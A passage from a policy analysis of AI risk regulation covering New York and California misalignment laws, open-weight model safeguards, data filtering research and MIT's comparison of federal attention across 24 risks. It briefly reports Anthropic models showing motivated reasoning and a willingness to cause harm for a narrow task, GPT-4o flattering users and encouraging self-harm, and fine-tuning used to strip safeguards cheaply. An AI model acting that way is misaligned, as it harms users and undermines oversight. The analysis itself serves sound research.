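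New York's law provides only part of this. Bot Mutiny notes that incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The public will get nothing from them until 2028, when anonymised annual summaries begin. The state will learn more about misalignment from the reports, but outside researchers may not learn much. Injured people can't sue under the act, though other laws may allow it.

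Critics worry that developers will carry out such duties instead of making their models safer. Under the New York and California laws, a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. Defenders argue that many of the duties would be trivial for companies already planning similar work, but a rule that costs a developer almost nothing because it changes almost nothing may also do little to reduce the risk.

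In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents of 2026 to poor operational security and two alignment failures: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both failures contributed to the incidents even though Anthropic had already disclosed them accurately to the public in system cards, the documents it publishes about its models.

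Independent evaluation could make procedural duties more demanding. In October 2026 the research organisation METR reviewed the misalignment section of an Anthropic risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and that the company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future, after Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators. A law could guarantee that access and abolish the veto before anyone agrees on how to measure alignment.

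## Misuse of open-weight models

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights later that year and people were soon downloading them more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses the two models to illustrate how much control a developer loses by publishing weights.

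A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, refuse a customer, and fix or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer. Filters that screen questions and answers run alongside the model, so anyone with the weights can leave them out. Safeguards trained into the model are harder to remove, but users can still train them away and share the altered copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model a little further for a new task, can weaken the safeguards by accident.

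Developers therefore have to do nearly all their mitigation before release, and it has to withstand people who are trying to undo it.

Some misuse is already common. Casper's group reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The harms that worry governments most, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, depend on more capable models. The largest of these need a lot of computing power and expertise to run, so Tse and colleagues think well-resourced groups pose most of the risk from them.

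### Filtering the training data

A model that has never read about a dangerous subject is harder to turn into an expert on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents, and a small language model could check the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the second check and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

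The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the researchers had removed, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attack of ten thousand steps would take about ten hours on a single advanced chip and cost roughly $50. O'Brien's group spent a day and a half filtering the data on 80 chips, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. By this rough comparison, the safeguard cost more than 200 times as much to install as to remove. An attacker also needs suitable data and some skill, which may be bigger obstacles than the price of computing.

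Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies, such as through a search tool. O'Brien's group found that another method, which scrambles the model's internal processing of a dangerous topic, could prevent this. But nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. They note that someone who can already find the documents may gain little from the model's help.

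Casper's group concludes that filtering works best for whole fields of science and engineering. It has done less to prevent toxic language or make models refuse harmful requests. Nobody yet knows whether filtering can remove dangerous hacking skills and leave the useful ones, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Other researchers have tried to remove knowledge more precisely. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured the effect as

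slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model / computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same level in medicine.

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 7,000, meaning that it had about as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents instead produced a slowdown of about 30.

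Filters also make mistakes, so to catch nearly all the dangerous text, a developer has to discard a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to avoid this by training the model to store knowledge of a subject in one part of the network, which they then deleted. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used several removable modules, which let them produce five versions of a model with one training run instead of five. A developer could publish a model without its virology module and offer the complete version to verified laboratories.

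The table compares these results. "Unlearning" means trying to erase knowledge from a model after it has learned it.

| Study | Knowledge removed | Largest model (parameters) | Cost or side effect | How well it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology relevant to weapons | 6.9 billion | Under 1% more computing; no loss seen on unrelated subjects | Up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning |
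| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Slightly worse at biology | Needed 13 times as much text to undo as unlearning |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 6% slower training on other subjects | Needed 7 times as much text to undo as unlearning |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language | 5 billion | Nearly as good as an unfiltered model on general text | About as well as filtering, in a small test |
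| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Almost no change on other proteins | Undone for about $50 to $80 |

Most of these models are much smaller than the leading open-weight ones. Filtering may be more effective in larger models, because Maiwald's group found that they cost more to restore. If the $50 estimate for O'Brien's model grew in proportion to the number of parameters, undoing the filtering on a trillion-parameter model would cost about $7,000. This is only a guess, but it suggests that filtering could deter casual misuse without stopping a well-funded group.

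### Other ways to reduce the risk

Developers can also train a finished model to resist tampering. Researchers often report that their methods withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples. According to Casper's group, however, the best methods have lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers attacked them, and those that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to papers using different attacks and measures, and proposes a common set of tests. Tamper resistance will not be a mature mitigation until researchers agree on such a set.

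A developer can test how dangerous a model becomes when someone tries to misuse it. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes before publishing it, and reported that the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability. Casper's group knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Testing is probably cheap compared with training, but it reduces the risk only if the developer is willing to withhold the model when the results are bad.

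A developer can also host the model for some months, see how people misuse it, and improve the safeguards before publishing the weights. A technical compromise is to publish most of the model and keep some layers on the company's servers, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. In either case, researchers and smaller companies have to wait for full access.

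Withholding a model's weights gives the most protection, provided nobody steals them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that some models might enable severe misuse if their weights are released, even with safeguards. For those models, the mitigation cost is the loss of everything people would have done with the weights.

Filtering has become a cheap mitigation for developers, but durable protection is still not cheap, because almost anyone with the skill to remove a safeguard can afford to do so.

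### Who would lose from a restriction

If open weights were restricted, researchers could no longer examine a model's internal workings or check its developer's claims independently. Some research on other AI risks depends on this access. Chen's group used AI agents to reduce ten alignment failures in a small open model, and Nemecek's group tested watermarks on two models that anyone can download. Restricting open weights could therefore make misalignment and deception more expensive to reduce. Restricting only the most capable models would spare much of this research, but not studies of problems that appear only in those models.

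Without open-weight models, small companies would have to rent models from a few large ones, which could raise prices or withdraw a model that a product depends on. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep patient records in-house, and it would lose that option unless a closed developer offered something similar. Tse's group also points to speakers of less common languages, whom large developers may not serve, and to security teams that adapt open models to find flaws in their own systems. Countries without a leading AI company would become more dependent on the United States and China.

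Most of these people have no say in whether a developer publishes its weights, but they have powerful allies. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter supporting open weights, according to *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026). The signatories asked for targeted measures against real risks instead of sweeping restrictions. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since organisations that run their own models need chips.

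Developers of closed models might gain from restrictions on open-weight models, which fits the view that regulation follows lobbying. Masnick (2026), in *open weights*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not initially sign the letter. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence attracted attention, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic says it opposes a ban on open-weight models, but Masnick, a critic of the company, thinks its proposals would remove most of what makes them useful.

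### When the strongest open models are Chinese

Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 (Hedlin, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, 2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese labs as the global default for developers who want a model they can download and modify.

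If the United States banned its own companies from publishing model weights, criminals could use Chinese models instead. The ban would mainly affect American developers and the people who prefer their models. The government could also forbid Americans to use Chinese models. Most companies would obey, but criminals would have little reason to, and people in other countries could still download those models and attack American targets.

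The short lag between closed and open-weight models limits what a country can gain by delaying open-weight releases on its own. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If an American company waited a year to publish its weights, it would lose a year of use by honest customers, while attackers might have to wait only a few months for a similar model from another developer.

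Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is one candidate, because the largest models need many advanced chips to train and a fair number to run. Cloud companies could make some misuse harder, even after a model's release, by checking their customers. An agreement between the United States and China would do more, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

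### What the law says

The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models above the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations.

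A common way to estimate a model's total is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1, published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, well above the EU AI Act's limit of 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of that year, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the limit, although DeepSeek reported that the model beat Llama 3.1 on many tests. The European Commission can designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk, but it has to identify the model first.

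Open models above the limit have the same main duties as closed ones. These duties will probably do the most good before release, while the developer still controls the model.

The United States has considered restrictions several times without adopting any. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, on the grounds that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan encourages open-weight models, partly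 to spread American technology abroad, and leaves release decisions to developers.

China also promotes open models, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for supporting open-source communities. Its main rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, cover services offered to the public in China, so they apply more clearly to a chatbot than to weights that foreigners download. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a Chinese standards body, has recommended clearer rules on risk disclosure and prohibited uses for open-source models.

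Some of the pressure for caution in China comes from a developer. Z.AI, which makes GLM, co-wrote the Tse group's framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. The voluntary framework recommends taking extra precautions at a lower level of danger for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't add protection to an open model later.

American policy became less settled in 2026. By July the Trump administration had reportedly considered banning or limiting open-weight models, partly out of concern about Chinese ones, which prompted the industry letter. Several proposals since then would let the government block dangerous models, whether open or closed:

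- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft with that power, a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).
- In October, Anthropic sent lawmakers a draft that would let the government stop the launch of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage (The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026)).
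- By early December, Congress had three further proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*). MONITOR would require a licence before release. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet federal safety standards, though most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

None of these proposals is law. If one passes, it could burden open models more than closed ones even without mentioning them. The developer of a closed model can win approval by promising to monitor users and fix problems, but the developer of an open model has to show that it is acceptable without those protections. Requiring a licence to publish weights could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear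 whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

### Why governments have regulated open weights lightly

The cost hypothesis attributes the light regulation to the lack of a cheap mitigation. No durable safeguard exists, and keeping weights private means giving up the large benefits of releasing them. But governments require some cheap mitigations that are easy to undo. People can remove many of the marks on AI-generated images, yet the EU, China and California all require them. Filtering training data is also cheap and its effects can be undone, but no major government specifically requires it. Governments may not have had time to do so, since O'Brien's group published its results only in August 2025, while image watermarks were already old when the first labelling laws passed.

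Another explanation is that governments think openness is worth the risk. American officials gave roughly this reason in 2024 and again in January 2025, and the EU wrote its exemption to encourage research and innovation. Slater reports that California lawmakers changed bills after open-source developers explained that they could not control how others used their software. If governments have examined the risk and found it modest compared with the benefits, light regulation reflects that judgment rather than neglect.

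This explanation is hard to separate from the cost hypothesis because mitigation cost includes lost openness, but the two predict different things. If governments are holding back because they lack a low-cost mitigation, rules should become stricter when someone invents a durable safeguard. If they are weighing risks against benefits, rules should become stricter as the models become more dangerous, even if safeguards don't improve.

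Events in 2026 fit the second prediction better. Researchers still had no durable safeguard, but open models were catching up with closed ones, and American politicians began drafting laws that could block a model's release. This evidence is weak because the bills also cover closed models and none has passed.

Governments may also regulate open models lightly because they think foreign competition would make a national restriction futile. This plausibly explains American caution now, but it is a weaker explanation for 2024. When US officials advised against restrictions in July 2024, the strongest open model was Meta's, so an American rule would have covered it. The EU has also applied its systemic-risk duties to large open models, wherever their developers are based, so its legislators evidently thought the duties could achieve something. In 2026, China's lead in open models gave American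 officials reason both to consider restrictions and to doubt that they would work.

The belief that openness is worth the risk therefore explains the early decisions best, though foreign competition has probably become more important since. However, the American assessment of 2024 covered much weaker models and assumed that the government would keep checking whether openness was still worth the risk. If officials rely on that assessment without repeating it, they could neglect the risks from the models of 2026, even if the decision was reasonable in 2024.

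## How legal attention compares across 24 AI risks

Four risks are too few to show whether risks that are cheap to mitigate generally get regulated. Two studies with overlapping teams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) allow a comparison across 24 AI risks. One counts the US federal documents that address each risk. The other records how severe experts think each risk is and how much they expect affordable measures to help.

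The 24 risks are types of harm, and only misalignment has its own entry. Harms from unlabelled synthetic content fall partly under fraud and partly under disinformation. Misuse by unverified customers and misuse of open-weight models both fall mostly under weapons and cyberattacks, even though checking customers costs much less than withholding a model's weights.

### How a language model scored 684 documents

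*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses 684 federal documents from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The documents include bills, enacted laws, executive orders and agency guidance, and all had their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each document from 1 to 3 on each risk. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, a 2 means it gives the risk a few sentences at most and no specific measures, and a 3 means it sets out detailed measures with clear procedures. For example, a bill that warned about AI scams in one sentence would score 2 for fraud, or 3 if it also set out how banks must check a caller's identity.

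The researchers then calculated two figures for each risk:

breadth = documents scoring 2 or 3 / all 684 documents

depth = documents scoring 3 / documents scoring 2 or 3.

Thirty-eight documents mention misalignment and ten of them cover it in detail, so its breadth is 5.6% and its depth is 26%.

| Risk | Documents | Breadth | In detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
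| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 72 | 44% |
| Fraud and scams | 160 | 23% | 62 | 39% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 19% | 50 | 38% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
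| False information | 91 | 13% | 25 | 27% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12% | 32 | 38% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12% | 24 | 29% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9% | 16 | 25% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 41 | 6% | 12 | 29% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 | 45% |
| Misalignment | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 | 5% |
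| Inequality and unemployment | 36 | 5% | 7 | 19% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | n/a |

Some of these counts are doubtful. The MIT AI Risk Initiative project that produced the scores chose Claude after comparing several models with human experts on only six documents. The Initiative found that the scoring tends to credit a document with covering a risk when the document only contains language about governance. Its *AI Governance Map* rejects the high count for "governance failure" because the model did not apply the term accurately enough.

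The figures for fraud and weapons may be swapped, because an appendix to the study prints the definition of weapons and cyberattacks beside the name "fraud" and vice versa. If the model used the definitions, weapons and cyberattacks appear in 160 documents and fraud in 112.

A more basic problem is that every document counts equally. One enacted text, which sets up a hydrology research fellowship and lists AI as a possible research priority, counts as much as a major executive order. Depth measures detail, not strictness, so a long bill that never passed can score higher than a short ban in force. The counts are therefore evidence of what federal officials and legislators have written about, but only indirect evidence of what anyone has to do.

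The sample also leaves out state and foreign law, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, which contain the main binding duties on misalignment. The January cut-off excludes the DNA screening policy of November 2026 and the recent bills that would let the government block a dangerous model.

AGORA mostly excludes general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. This makes old harms look less regulated than they are. Fraud is a crime whether or not it involves AI, and civil rights law already covers much discrimination. Few older laws cover misalignment, so the exclusion explains less of its low count.

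### What the counts suggest on their own

Part of the ranking seems to fit the cost hypothesis. System security ranks first, and companies have decades of experience securing computer systems, with known prices and established tests. Only nine documents mention harmful interactions between large numbers of AI agents, a risk nobody has a mature method for preventing.

Mitigation cost predicts legal attention poorly for other risks. Developers can screen out much toxic content with filters, yet it appears in 38 documents, the same number as misalignment. Wind and solar power are now usually the cheapest new sources of electricity for a data centre, yet environmental harm also appears in 38 documents, and only two cover it in detail. General criminal and environmental law may explain some of this.

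Transparency is the opposite kind of exception, because it gets legal attention despite being hard to achieve. Researchers still cannot reliably explain why a large model gives a particular answer, but 163 documents mention the problem and 72 cover it in detail. As with misalignment in California and New York, a government can require disclosure or documentation before a technical solution exists.

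Documents that mention misalignment aren't unusually vague about it either. Its depth of 26% is about the same as that of privacy and slightly above that of system security. Small differences mean little here, because with only 38 documents, one more detailed text would raise the figure by nearly three percentage points. But there is no sign in the federal record that authors who mention misalignment are especially short of measures to propose.

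### What experts expect affordable measures to achieve

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

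For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Suppose an expert gave the five levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points. The chance of catastrophe would be 15%, and the expected severity would be

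(10 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 25 × 4 + 15 × 5) / 100 = 3.15.

The experts did this for two futures. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new AI-specific mitigations. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

On average, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at about 17% under business as usual and 9% with affordable measures. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the estimate fell from 21.5% to 12%. The experts evidently think affordable measures can reduce even the gravest risks. Most of them would probably disagree with a legislator who neglected misalignment on the grounds that nothing affordable would reduce it.

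The experts' written comments were gloomier than the averages. In the final round, the researchers showed them an AI-generated summary of a dozen comments on misalignment, and it consisted mostly of doubts about affordable measures. One expert expected such measures to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount". The averages and the comments may both be accurate, since people with strong doubts may have been more likely to write them down. Halving a risk also doesn't necessarily make it acceptable, since a 9% chance of catastrophe within five years is still very high.

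Saeri's group kept the description of affordable measures vague on purpose, because a stated budget might have steered the answers. But one expert may have imagined a few extra tests while another imagined a licensing system. The survey did not ask which measures would work, what they would cost, or how tractable each risk was. A large expected reduction is a sign that a risk might be cheap to reduce, but not an estimate of mitigation cost.

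### Comparing attention with expected reductions

The published figures include both catastrophe estimates for seven of the 24 risks. For two of those seven, some of the figures come from a trade press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The article misreports which risk worried the experts most, but its other figures for these two risks match the survey's where both give them.

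| Risk | Documents | Business as usual | With affordable measures | Fall in points | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| False information | 91 | 12.8% | 7% | 6 | 45% |
| Misalignment | 38 | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
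| Environmental harm | 38 | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, rank the risks by number of documents and again by expected fall, with tied risks sharing the average rank. Then square the difference between each risk's two ranks and add up the results. Here the total is 13, so for *n* = 7 risks

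rank correlation = 1 − (6 × 13) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 78/336 ≈ 0.77.

Federal documents have focused more on the risks that experts expect affordable measures to reduce most. If the fraud and weapons counts are reversed, correcting them still gives a correlation of 0.71. Counting only detailed documents also gives 0.71.

This correlation is the best support for the cost hypothesis in the two datasets, but it is fragile. Seven risks in random order would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, roughly 5% of the time. The seven are also far from a random sample. They were published because experts rated them as severe, resistant to mitigation or unusually responsive to it, and they include none of the three risks with the most documents.

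Saeri's group also points out that a risk with a high starting estimate has more room to fall. Using the share of the risk removed, which is a fairer measure in this respect, lowers the correlation to 0.56.

Much of the remaining correlation depends on competitive dynamics, the danger that companies or countries racing each other will release unsafe systems. This risk has the most documents and the largest fall on either measure. But a federal document about competing with China may be meant to help win the race rather than make it safer, and a model that over-credits documents could easily count it as covering the risk. Only 16% of the documents that mention this risk cover it in detail. Without competitive dynamics, the correlation between documents and the share of risk removed is about 0.3, which is very weak evidence of a relationship when there are only six risks to compare.

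Cause and effect could also run the other way. Saeri's group suggests that experts may have expected larger reductions where mitigation was already under way. If earlier laws and guidance had started that work, legal attention would explain the experts' optimism.

Comparing misalignment with false information is more informative than the overall correlation. Experts expected affordable measures to lower the estimate for misalignment by eight points and the estimate for false information by six, a similar share of each. Yet false information appears in more than twice as many documents, so something other than the experts' view of affordable mitigation must explain the gap. One explanation may be familiarity, since members of Congress have always dealt with false claims.

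Across all 24 risks in the survey, expected severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale with affordable measures, so the largest reduction was only about one and a half times the smallest. The number of documents varies far more, with system security appearing in about 37 times as many as multi-agent risks. Unless legislators respond very sharply to small differences in expected reductions, those differences can't explain most of the variation in attention.

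The narrow range may partly be an artefact of the survey. An expert with no particular policy in mind could have applied the same standard reduction to every risk. Different people also rated different risks, from 34 experts on environmental harm to 163 on transparency, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. A survey that described one specific measure and its price for each risk might find much larger differences.

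### Whether severity predicts attention better

Among the seven risks, the number of documents governments have written about a risk is almost uncorrelated with its estimated chance of catastrophe under business as usual (rank correlation 0.04). This suggests that governments don't simply write most about the worst dangers.

Power centralisation, in which a few companies or governments gain control through AI, is the clearest example of a mismatch between expected severity and legal attention. Experts ranked it fourth of the 24 risks for expected severity, but only 21 documents mention it and one covers it in detail. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th but appears in 82.

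The severity ranking is uncertain. The top five risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49, and the 95% confidence interval for a catastrophe from power centralisation runs from 12% to 25%. The experts also answered in late 2025, but some of the documents date from 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Legislators who wrote about biased hiring software in 2021 were not necessarily ignoring misalignment as experts understood it in 2025. A count of documents from 2026 alone might match the severity ranking more closely, especially after that year's security incidents.

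Even so, severity predicts legal attention less well than expected reduction does in these data, and the surveyed experts gave a reason why some severe risks might stay neglected. They attributed the persistence of power centralisation partly to AI companies being well placed to keep the technology's benefits. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that such problems may need competition policy and labour protections as well as safeguards on models. These measures don't require an invention, but they would take money or power from organised companies, and Wilson expected reform to be difficult under those conditions.

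Visible victims seem to matter more for depth than for breadth. Toxic content, discrimination, fraud, and weapons and cyberattacks all have a depth of around 40% or more, and each can harm identifiable people. Environmental harm, power centralisation, inequality and the devaluation of human effort all have a depth below 20%. These harms are spread across whole populations, and it is hard to prove that AI caused any one person's loss. This supports the view that political demand shapes the more detailed rules. However, the risks were grouped this way after their depths were known, and transparency has a high depth without an obvious victim.

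### Familiar problems and the government's own offices

Hung's group offers another explanation. Risks that fit an established area of regulation, such as privacy or system security, attract more documents than harms that are indirect, cumulative or nobody's clear responsibility. An official who writes about system security can borrow from existing standards and assign the work to an existing agency. This explanation overlaps with the cost hypothesis, because a familiar problem is more likely to have a mature mitigation, but the official may be borrowing a legal category rather than a technical fix.

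The study's figures for economic sectors support the same conclusion. The language model used the same three-point scale to record which of 14 sectors each document addressed.

| Sector | Documents | In detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 282 | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 269 | 69% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 67 | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 36 | 39% |

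The surveyed experts gave finance the highest possible vulnerability rating on 17 of the 24 risks. They rated public administration less vulnerable than other sectors to most of the risks. Federal documents nevertheless address public administration about four times as often, and in more detail. Laws that AGORA leaves out already regulate finance and health care heavily, so the gap in actual protection is probably smaller than the gap in document coverage.

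Legal authority may explain much of the difference, as it did with DNA screening. A president can tell federal agencies how to buy and use AI, but a new duty on every bank or AI developer usually requires an act of Congress. A risk may therefore get early rules because it arises inside federal agencies, even if reducing it there costs as much as it does elsewhere.
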